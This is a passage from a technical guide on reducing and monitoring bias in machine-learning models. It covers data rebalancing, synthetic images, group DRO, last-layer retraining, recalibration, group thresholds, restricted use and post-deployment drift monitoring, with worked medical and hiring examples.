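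The benefits were smaller with a more accurate model, a vision transformer. For four of the nine diagnoses, AEquity recommended no change to the usual mix. For the other five, it left a slightly smaller gap than balancing did, but the AUROC for Black patients was lower than with balanced data in three of them and about one point higher in the other two, pneumonia and consolidation. Developers should therefore check that a smaller gap comes from better results for the disadvantaged group. Another limitation is that AEquity measures how hard a group's images are to reconstruct, which may differ from how hard they are to diagnose.

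### Oversampling in hiring

Oversampling can change the mix of outcomes in the training data as well as the size of each group. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,501 applicants to a US service company. The models predicted the company's screening decisions from questionnaires, interview transcripts or both. The company had passed 60% of White, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants.

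US regulators commonly compare such rates by dividing one group's by another's, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The researchers repeated successful Black and Hispanic applicants in the training data until all three groups had the same pass rate. The table shows results for the most accurate model of each type before and after this change, with each model passing half of all applicants.

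| Input | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 60.2% → 58.7% | 0.627 → 0.715 | 0.674 → 0.720 |
| Interviews | 69.6% → 69.7% | 0.712 → 0.742 | 0.625 → 0.647 |
| Both | 70.6% → 69.3% | 0.715 → 0.747 | 0.611 → 0.649 |

Every ratio improved, but all remained below 0.8. When the researchers went further and gave Black and Hispanic applicants a pass rate 1.4 times that of White applicants in the training data, the average Black/White ratio for questionnaire models reached 0.844. Average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.4%, not far above the 50.6% that a model would get by rejecting everyone.

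Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions. If some of those decisions were unfair, a model that corrected them would be less accurate, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the models chose worse employees. Checking that would require records of job performance, which the company's data did not include.

Also making the groups equal in size usually raised the ratios by only about 0.01. Adding invented applicants, created by interpolating between similar real ones, worked about as well as repeating real applicants.

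### Synthetic data

Generative models can produce more varied examples than interpolation can. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) made one of the strongest cases for using them. They trained image generators on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, then added the synthetic images to the real training data.

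The gains from synthetic images were largest where real data were scarce and on images from other sources. In one skin experiment, the training data contained at most 100 images from the less common sex. Adding synthetic images raised sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 27% on images from the original source and by 64% on images from other sources. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy with synthetic images was 48.5% higher than with no augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than with varying the colours of the real images.

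The skin-image generator was also trained on real, unlabelled photographs from the other places, so some of the improvement there may have come from those photographs. A developer without access to the new site would not have them. Ktena and colleagues do not offer synthetic images as a replacement for representative data.

General-purpose generators have since made this approach easier to try. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, which takes instructions in ordinary language. One of their models estimated people's age group from ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. Its training data included relatively few people aged 44 or under, or 60 or over. Adding synthetic images of the younger group raised the average AUROC from 0.719 (95% interval 0.696–0.743) to 0.747 (0.723–0.769).

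The intervals overlap, and 0.747 was the best of several combinations, so the true gain may be smaller, but performance improved in every combination the researchers tried. When they replaced 240 real images with 240 synthetic ones, the AUROC was 0.729. The synthetic images were therefore about as useful for this task as the real ones they replaced.

The same study also found that raw synthetic images contained watermarks and unusual borders. A pneumonia model trained on them had an AUROC of 0.643 on one set of real X-rays, compared with 0.792 after the researchers cropped the images. If a developer adds synthetic images for only one group or diagnosis, a model can learn to use such marks as a shortcut. Some models trained only on synthetic images also overestimated patients' risk, even when their AUROC was good.

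Peng and colleagues warn that an image generator may reproduce stereotypes, or produce images that resemble public test data it saw in training. Their model for retinal detachment had an AUROC of 0.963 on a public dataset but 0.663 on a private one. An existing eye model's AUROC fell slightly more, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the private cases may have been harder. In either case, we can tell whether synthetic images have helped only by testing on real ones from the target population.

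### Spending a limited budget

Suppose the developer in the running example can afford 2,000 new cases. A sensible order is:

1. **Check the labels.** If they record the cost of care instead of illness, or if doctors often miss the disease in group B, new cases will repeat the error.
2. **Set aside real cases for testing.** With 100 people from group B, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of about nine points. With 1,000, the margin is about three points. This may take half the budget, but without it the developer could not tell whether the other half had helped.
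3. **Try the free options.** These include oversampling group B and using a different type of model.
4. **Estimate the value of more data.** The developer can train on all of group A and on 125, 250 and then 500 cases from group B, repeating each step with different random selections. If accuracy for group B rises from 62% to 66% to 70%, doubling its data again might add about four points. If it goes from 69% to 70% to 70%, better images or additional measurements are probably a better use of the money. With too few cases for this test, the developer can check how separate the groups' features are.
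5. **Buy a small batch from each possible source.** The site where the system will be used is the natural first choice. For any other source, the developer should compare its outcome rates and definitions with those of the site, then retrain the model and check the results for every group.
6. **Buy the rest in stages.** The developer should stop when further cases no longer improve results for group B, or when they start to harm another group. Synthetic images are worth trying if group B is too rare or too hard to reach.

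## Adjusting the model, its threshold or its permitted use

A developer who cannot get enough new data can still change how the model learns from the existing data, how the system uses its scores, or which cases it handles. Most of these remedies require knowing which groups people belong to, at least for a small sample, and all of them require enough cases from each group to check the result.

### Importance weighting

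An importance weight makes a training example count for more or less. If p(x) is the share of cases of kind x in the training data and q(x) is their share in the target population, the weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

In the running example, the weights are 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for group A and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for group B. Group B's cases then carry 40% of the total weight, which matches the group's share of the target population. The method assumes that each group's members in the training data are similar to its members in the target population.

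Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. The effective sample size measures this cost:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 1,000 cases, 950 of them from group A, the effective size is 1,000² / (950 × 0.63² + 50 × 8²), or about 279. A weighted average over the 1,000 cases is therefore about as uncertain as an unweighted average over 279. A developer can make the average more stable by using the square roots of the weights, 0.79 and 2.83, but the weighted data will then match the intended mix less closely. Group B has only 16% of the total weight under this scheme, and the effective size rises to about 804.

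Weights cannot help if a group is absent from the training data, because p(x) is zero and there are no examples to weight. The same problem can occur within a group. If the data include nobody over 60 from group B, a weight of 8 makes the group's younger members count for more but adds no information about older members.

Weights may also have no lasting effect on a large neural network. They determine which errors a simple model makes, but a large network can often classify every training example correctly, leaving no errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes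 through the data. Discarding examples of one animal did have a lasting effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored only part of the weights' influence.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that such failures of importance weighting had always involved loss functions with exponential tails, including the usual one for classification. A different loss function may therefore preserve the effect of the weights.

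Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why loss weights help early in training. In their simplified network, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times sooner. Loss weights can make it learn both at the same speed, but the network ends in the same state with or without them. They then trained a real network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network could separate the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With them, it had improved on all four by about step 70.

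As the network trains, the developer should plot each group's accuracy on validation data, which are examples kept aside for choosing settings, to see whether weighting has worked. If group B's accuracy is nearly 100% on the training data but stays low on the validation data, the network has probably memorised its few examples from group B.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of the group for which the model does worst:

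minimise, over all models, the largest of the groups' average losses.

The loss is a measure of error that also takes account of how confident the model was. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate each group's average loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls the speed of adjustment, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
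3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose groups A and B start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, much larger than usual, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65. The developer doesn't need to know the target population's mix of groups, but does need a group label for every training example. If one group's cases are hard because its images are blurred, the method may reduce accuracy for other groups with little gain.

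*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that group DRO can fail on large networks for the same reason as importance weighting. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

| Training method | Average accuracy: ordinary | Average accuracy: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: group DRO |
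|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, long training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly in every group, so group DRO had almost no differences in training error between groups to reduce. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents this. Early stopping helped on a language task, but the penalty did not.

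Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training, because their training results usually predict their test results less well. In the running example, the added term is 4.4 times as large for group B as for group A.

Newer studies confirm that group DRO can help but can still leave one group with poor results. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested it on income prediction after a shift in people's education. The worst group's accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the paper's own method, which is still not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

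Missing group labels may be less of an obstacle than they were. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) presents a method that can estimate the groups. Across five tabular datasets, its worst-group accuracy averaged 72.6% with estimated groups and 73.7% with true groups. Group DRO averaged 71.8% with true groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

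A neural network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers extract from the input. If those features already include the useful ones, the developer may only need to change how the last layer weighs them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give evidence from pictures of land birds and water birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The network's accuracy for the worst group was 73.8% on similar pictures and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

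Their remedy has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the others fixed.
3. Take examples that the network has not seen, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to them, with a penalty that removes unhelpful features.

The researchers repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the results. On the hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Retraining takes minutes, and only the new examples need group labels. But retraining cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned.

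Other researchers had reported gains from retraining even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets, varying the balance of the training data and the new examples while keeping the size of each fixed. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the new examples were better balanced than the training data. In the running example, retraining on another sample with a 95:5 mix would probably not help.

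Giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong can improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues describe, uses weights proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples with wrong labels also get extra weight, so this method is risky if the labels are unreliable.

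### When the group is very small

The best results for group DRO and last-layer retraining come from datasets with hundreds of examples in the smallest group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested both methods with far fewer. In eight of its nine image tasks, each minority group had 8 training examples and 2 validation examples. The table gives averages over all nine tasks.

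| Method | Mean of the groups' accuracies | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation alters training images so that the model's answer changes. An expert judges whether the correct answer has also changed, and the developer adds the images where it has not to the training set. In this experiment the expert was a model trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that the others lacked. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training.

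The averages hide some failures. In smile recognition, group DRO lowered the worst group's accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. If a group has only two validation examples, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer can easily choose the wrong version of a model. Methods that train without group labels do not avoid this problem. In the comparisons in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the researchers still needed group labels to choose the final version of every model.

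### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match the outcomes in recent cases, without changing the model. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the original score rises.

Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk of illness for each of 200 people in group B, but 40 of them are ill. Recalibration raises their predicted risk to 20%. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they will now treat all 200. A prediction of 10% is correct for group A, so nothing changes for that group.

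Recalibration needs fewer cases than retraining, but a small sample leaves the true risk uncertain. The 95% interval for that risk is 15–26% when 40 out of 200 people are ill, but 8–42% when 4 out of 20 are. Recalibration also cannot make the model better at telling ill people from healthy people within a group, because it keeps the order of their scores. The developer should test the recalibrated model on new cases from each group, since a curve fitted to everyone together may suit only the largest group.

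In their intensive-care study, Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing good additional data matters more than recalibration. Models with the best added source and no recalibration nearly always beat recalibrated models with the worst source. This comparison is tilted towards their conclusion because it sets the best choice of data against the worst, but it does show that recalibration often cannot make up for unsuitable data.

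### Separate thresholds

Treating people in group B at an original score of 10%, but people in group A only above 15%, amounts to using a different threshold for each group. A developer can also set separate thresholds directly. In this example, each group has 100 ill people and 900 healthy ones.

| Thresholds | Group A: ill people caught | Group A: false alarms | Group B: ill people caught | Group B: false alarms |
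|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 90 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 70 | 36 | 70 | 45 |

Lowering group B's threshold catches 20 more ill people but also causes 135 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary follow-up test.

The main ethical objection is that two people with the same score receive different decisions because of their group. A common reply is that equal scores do not mean equal risk if the model underestimates risk in one group. This reply is strongest when the developer has good evidence of miscalibration, and weaker for a broad category such as "Asian", because a correction that is right on average may be wrong for many people in the category.

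The law can rule out separate thresholds even when they would correct a bias. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU, a threshold based on ethnicity would require data on each person's ethnicity every time the system is used. The exception in Article 4a of the AI Act seems unsuited to this, because it requires the developer to delete the data after correcting the bias.

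Some alternatives avoid these objections. Group DRO uses group labels only during training, so the finished system can apply one threshold without data on anyone's ethnicity. If the problem comes from equipment, the developer can set a separate threshold for each type of device, such as iPhones and Android phones in a skin-cancer app. The developer could also lower the threshold for everyone, but this would cause more false alarms in group A too. Users may resist changing a shared threshold if it makes the system less useful to them, as the dispute over British police face searches showed.

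### Equality by making some people worse off

The option in the last row of the threshold table makes the groups equal by missing 20 more ill people in group A, an avoidable harm that benefits nobody in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They argue that many fairness methods allow it because these methods measure only the gap between groups, and that it can rarely be justified in practice.

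Levelling down differs from cases where one group's loss is necessary for another's gain. If a clinic has only 160 follow-up appointments, it may have to see fewer people from group A to catch more illness in group B. People can reasonably disagree about that choice, but the harm to group A does make a benefit to group B possible.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group. Group A already meets this standard, so the developer would keep group A's threshold and lower group B's until the system caught 85 of the 100 ill people in group B. Sensitivity would still differ by five points between the groups. The hospital would still have to justify the minimum and decide how many false alarms to accept.

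Equal error rates can also conflict with calibration if prevalence differs between the groups. With equal error rates, a positive result is less reliable in the group where the illness is rarer, as in the earlier screening example.

### Corrections that did not hold at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. They used six chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For the main experiment, they trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on the other five datasets. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with various settings.

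The researchers measured fairness as the gap between groups in the share of ill people whom the model missed. With ordinary training, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. To test whether the models had encoded demographic information, the researchers froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to predict age, sex or race from them. Models whose features better predicted these traits tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the task of recognising a normal X-ray.

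This suggests, but does not prove, that the models used age, sex or race as shortcuts. Older patients' X-rays also differ from younger patients' in ways that matter for diagnosis, and some diseases are harder to see in older patients.

Several corrections worked in Boston. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the age groups, which group DRO and adversarial training closed with little change in AUROC. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the main model's features, and the main model is trained to make this difficult.

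Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC at other sites, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race together. Across the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation was negative in 5, positive but below 0.5 in 3, and at least 0.5 in the other 8.

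In another test, a model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Some corrections also had side effects at the original hospital. In the normal X-ray task, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

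Yang and colleagues recommend choosing, among models with good overall performance, the one whose features reveal the least about demographic traits. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and trait, this led to smaller average gaps between groups than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the Boston data. Their reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, is far smaller than a rank test on 42 pairs of results could give, probably because they counted 1,000 random resamples as separate results, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the five external datasets, only Stanford's recorded race, so the external results for race come from it alone.

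Research on the same Boston and Stanford collections supports removing demographic information. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched and distorted the training images, which made demographic traits harder for a model to detect. This reduced disparities in error rates by 22% for sex and 14% for age, but only 5% for race. The method is easy to try because it needs no group labels.

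A correction may fail at a new site if the cases within a group differ from those in the training data. Group DRO assumes that they stay the same, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). In that paper's experiments, changing the mix of bird species within a minority group notably lowered the worst group's accuracy for most of the methods compared. The same problem could arise at a hospital that treats older patients with more advanced disease. In the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, removing group information by making the groups' features more alike only slightly reduced a model's sensitivity to the mix of its training data.

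### Restricting use

If no correction works well enough, the developer can limit the cases that the system handles. The developer can have the system abstain, passing a case to a person if its confidence is low or the case looks unlike the training data. The developer can also state in the instructions that the system is not for use on certain people or images. Either the developer or the organisation using the system can withdraw it.

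The table compares these options for the running example, in a target population of 1,000 people. It assumes that doctors are right in 90% of the cases they see in each group. It also assumes that model 1 abstains on 30 people from group A and 200 from group B, then makes 18 errors on the rest of group A and 30 on the rest of group B.

| Option | Cases for doctors | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total errors |
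|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 for everyone | 0 | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| Model 1 with abstention | 230 | 21 | 50 | 71 |
| Model 1 for group A only | 400 | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| Model 2 for everyone | 0 | 42 | 48 | 90 |
| No system | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Abstention halves the total number of errors, but group B would still do better if doctors saw all its members. If doctors were right less than about 86% of the time, abstention would lead to fewer errors overall than excluding group B. Referred cases may also be harder than average, and people in group B may have to wait longer for a decision. A developer should therefore report how often the system abstains in each group and the resulting errors, including those made by doctors.

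Abstention does not reliably protect against shortcuts, because a model can be confident and wrong about a familiar kind of case. In the earlier pneumonia example, 97% of people at the first hospital whose image came from a fixed machine and showed no shadow were healthy. A model trained there would be equally confident that such people at the second hospital were healthy, although 20% of them are ill.

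Instructions that exclude certain cases work only if staff can recognise those cases and have somewhere else to send them. Software can enforce some exclusions, for example by rejecting an image from an untested camera. It is usually better to exclude the source of the problem than a demographic group. If a skin-cancer system fails on palms and soles whatever the patient's skin colour, the developer can exclude those parts of the body for everyone. If it fails there only for Black patients, excluding palms and soles for everyone would deny other patients a tool that works for them, but it would avoid a rule based on race.

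Withdrawing the system is the right choice if it does worse than existing practice and the developer cannot separate the cases it handles well from the rest. It may also be right if the label itself is wrong, as when a model predicts the cost of care instead of illness, because limiting the system to certain cases would not correct the label. A hospital that withdraws a system needs enough trained staff to take over, so it should plan for this before it starts using the system.

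## Monitoring the system after deployment

A system that passes every test before release can still fail later, because patients, equipment and working practices change. The organisation that uses the system can monitor its inputs, outputs and errors. Inputs and outputs are available immediately. Errors matter most, but staff can count them only after they learn the true outcomes, which may take months.

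### Inputs, outputs and errors

To detect drift in the inputs, the operator compares each month's data with data from an earlier period, using the distance measures described earlier. A large change may be harmless. In the running example, model 1 is 96% accurate for group A and 70% for group B. If group B's share of patients fell from 40% to 20%, the inputs would change substantially, but overall accuracy would rise from 85.6% to 90.8%.

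A stable average can also hide falling accuracy for one group. If accuracy for group B fell from 70% to 62% while its share of patients fell from 40% to 31%, overall accuracy would stay at about 85.5%.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models over ten years of surgery at US veterans' hospitals. Overall performance and the gaps between groups often changed independently of each other. The readmission model became less accurate overall, while the gap between Black and White patients stayed about the same. The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both groups, but more for Black patients.

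Changes in a model's output are easy to see but hard to interpret. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff then temporarily switched the model off. The rise alone was not enough to tell whether more patients had sepsis or the model was making more mistakes.

The number of patients a system flags can also stay nearly steady while its accuracy falls for one group. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, 400 of them from group B, and 5% of each group are ill. Group B then has 20 ill patients a month. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the system flags 18 of them, along with 38 healthy people in group B. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags 54 people instead of 56, a drop that is hard to distinguish from chance, which often moves the monthly total by seven.

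### How long detection takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic needs

n = (1.96√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 86 true cases.

Group B takes more than four months to produce that many, and by then the system will have missed about nine more ill people than it should have. If doctors need two months to confirm a diagnosis, the clinic will wait more than six months. The formula also assumes the original 90% is exact.

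Monitoring only overall sensitivity is even slower. If nothing changes for group A, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%, and detecting that drop takes about 484 cases, or almost ten months at 50 cases a month.

### Control charts for each group

The formula is for a single test at the end of the period. Repeating the test every month raises the chance of a false alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits monthly checks because it adds up small signs of deterioration and ignores isolated bad months.

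For group B, the clinic expects two missed cases a month and allows one more for chance. Each month it adds the number of missed cases to a running total and subtracts three. If the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. If it reaches four, the clinic investigates.

| Month | Missed cases | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
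| 4 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 (alarm) |

No single month here is unusual, because even a system with 90% sensitivity would miss five or more cases in a month about once in two years. With exactly 20 true cases a month, this chart gives a false alarm about once in ten years and detects a fall in sensitivity to 80% after about four months on average. An operator monitoring 20 groups of this size would get a false alarm roughly every six months.

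Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM of the gap between two groups, using simulated patients. One group had commercial health insurance. The other had no insurance or was on Medicaid, the US public scheme for people on low incomes. The gap was the difference in sensitivity or in the false-alarm rate, whichever was larger. The researchers measured it in successive windows of 1,200 patients:

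1. Calculate the average gap over eight baseline windows.
2. For each new window, add the gap to the running total, then subtract the baseline average and an allowance of 0.005. Reset the total to zero if it is negative.
3. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold, which is a multiple of the standard deviation in the baseline windows (with a minimum of 0.15).

Researchers simulated 16 diseases in each of three populations, for a total of 48 runs. Partway through each run, they made the model worse for the less well insured group.

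| Threshold | Deteriorations detected | Average delay, if detected | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows (1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows (3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 |

These averages don't describe any single population well. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and 7 of the 8 missed deteriorations came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit a different one.

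The short baseline is probably part of the problem. The gap had a standard deviation of about 0.05 from window to window, so an average over eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance. If the baseline were too low by one standard error, the total would climb by about 0.013 per window even if nothing had changed. A longer baseline from the operator's own site would reduce this error.

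The gap in error rates between two groups can stay the same while both groups get worse, and it widens if only the better-served group improves. The operator should therefore chart each group's error rate as well as the gap.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Specialists may have time to check only a few cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such checks with the guesses of a second model, which predicts the label of every case. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

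predicted error on unchecked cases + (true error on checked cases − predicted error on checked cases).

Suppose specialists check 100 of 1,000 cases, chosen at random, and find that the system was wrong in 14. According to the second model, the system was wrong in 10 of those 100 cases and in 12% of the other 900. The estimated error rate is 12% + (14% − 10%) = 16%.

The correction in brackets removes the second model's bias, however poor that model is. A good second model also makes the estimate more precise. If the model and the specialists disagree on only 6 of the 100 checked cases about whether the system was wrong, the margin of error falls from 6.8 points with the specialists' checks alone to 5.2 points. Without the second model, specialists would need to check about 170 cases to get the same precision.

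Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since release exceeds an upper bound on the error before release by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average error since release never exceeds the error before release by more than this tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that the operator sets, no matter how often the operator checks. The researchers set this level at 25% in most experiments.

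The guarantee holds only if the checked cases are a random sample of all current cases, and it does not limit how long the alarm takes to sound after a real deterioration. In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the true error crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using true labels alone. A method without any new labels raised no alarm. For a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

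The average error rate since release also responds slowly when a system has a long good record. Suppose the error rate is 10% for two years and then doubles, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The average will not exceed 15% until another two years have passed. The operator can restart the calculation every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To protect small groups, the operator also needs a separate calculation for each group, with its own random checks.

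### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Sometimes true labels are not available early because the outcome has not happened yet. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel and receives the labels 37 days late.

Suppose the records show that customers are listening less. If they really are, more of them will probably cancel. But a failed link between two databases could also make the records show zero listening for active customers, whose risk of cancelling hasn't changed. The inputs shift in the same way in both cases, but the second requires repairing the link rather than retraining the model.

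Importance weights can estimate performance after a real change in the customers, but they can mislead after a fault. In one simulation of a failed link, the estimate of the F1 score from weights alone was wrong by 0.16 on average. Simply assuming that nothing had changed was wrong by 0.09. The researchers therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately:

1. Take earlier data for which the outcomes are known.
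2. Introduce the same faults. For example, if age is now missing from 60% of records, delete it from 60% of the earlier ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Weight the earlier cases to match the current mix of people, using only information that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers made some data go missing.

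| Data | Assume no change | Importance weights alone | Faults and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music customers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Repeating the last step with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much fixing that fault would help. In a 12-week illustration with the music service, a failed link affected many customer profiles in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a table of payment codes would have helped most. The size of a change in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to what needs fixing.

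These results are somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method information about all of them. The method also assumes that similar people still have similar outcomes. In week 8 of the illustration, the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. An operator can use such estimates as an early warning, but should replace them with true results as the labels arrive.

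### When the system changes its own evidence

True outcomes can also mislead once people act on the system's predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients will develop a serious infection unless doctors intervene. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 patients who would have stayed well. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 infections.

| | If nobody acted | After treatment |
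|---|---|---|
| Infections among the 170 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Infections among the other 830 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of flagged patients who develop an infection | 47% | 24% |

The model has prevented 40 infections, but it looks worse in the records than it did in testing. A new model trained on these records would estimate such patients' risk at 24%, and doctors who trusted it might stop treating them.

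Comparisons between groups can also be misleading. If treatment prevented only a quarter of the infections among flagged patients in another group of the same size, there would be 60 recorded infections among that group's flagged patients and 20 among the rest. Apparent sensitivity would be 75%, so the model would seem to work better for the group that benefits less from it.

In policing, by contrast, the error usually makes a forecast look right. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each patrol finds five offences a month wherever it goes. Past records show slightly more crime in district A, so a model sends eight of ten patrols there. That month, they find 40 offences in A and 10 in B, which appears to confirm the forecast. If the police retrain the model on these totals, it will become more confident that A has more crime.

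Comparing offences found per patrol between areas would reveal the mistake in this example. As with the weapon searches described earlier, that comparison is reliable only if the places searched are chosen at random, so the police would need to assign a share of patrols by lottery. A bank can similarly lend to a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject.

Some companies already keep such control groups. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), two of seven focus groups described making predictions for some customers without acting on them. Two others said regulation or business risk prevented this.

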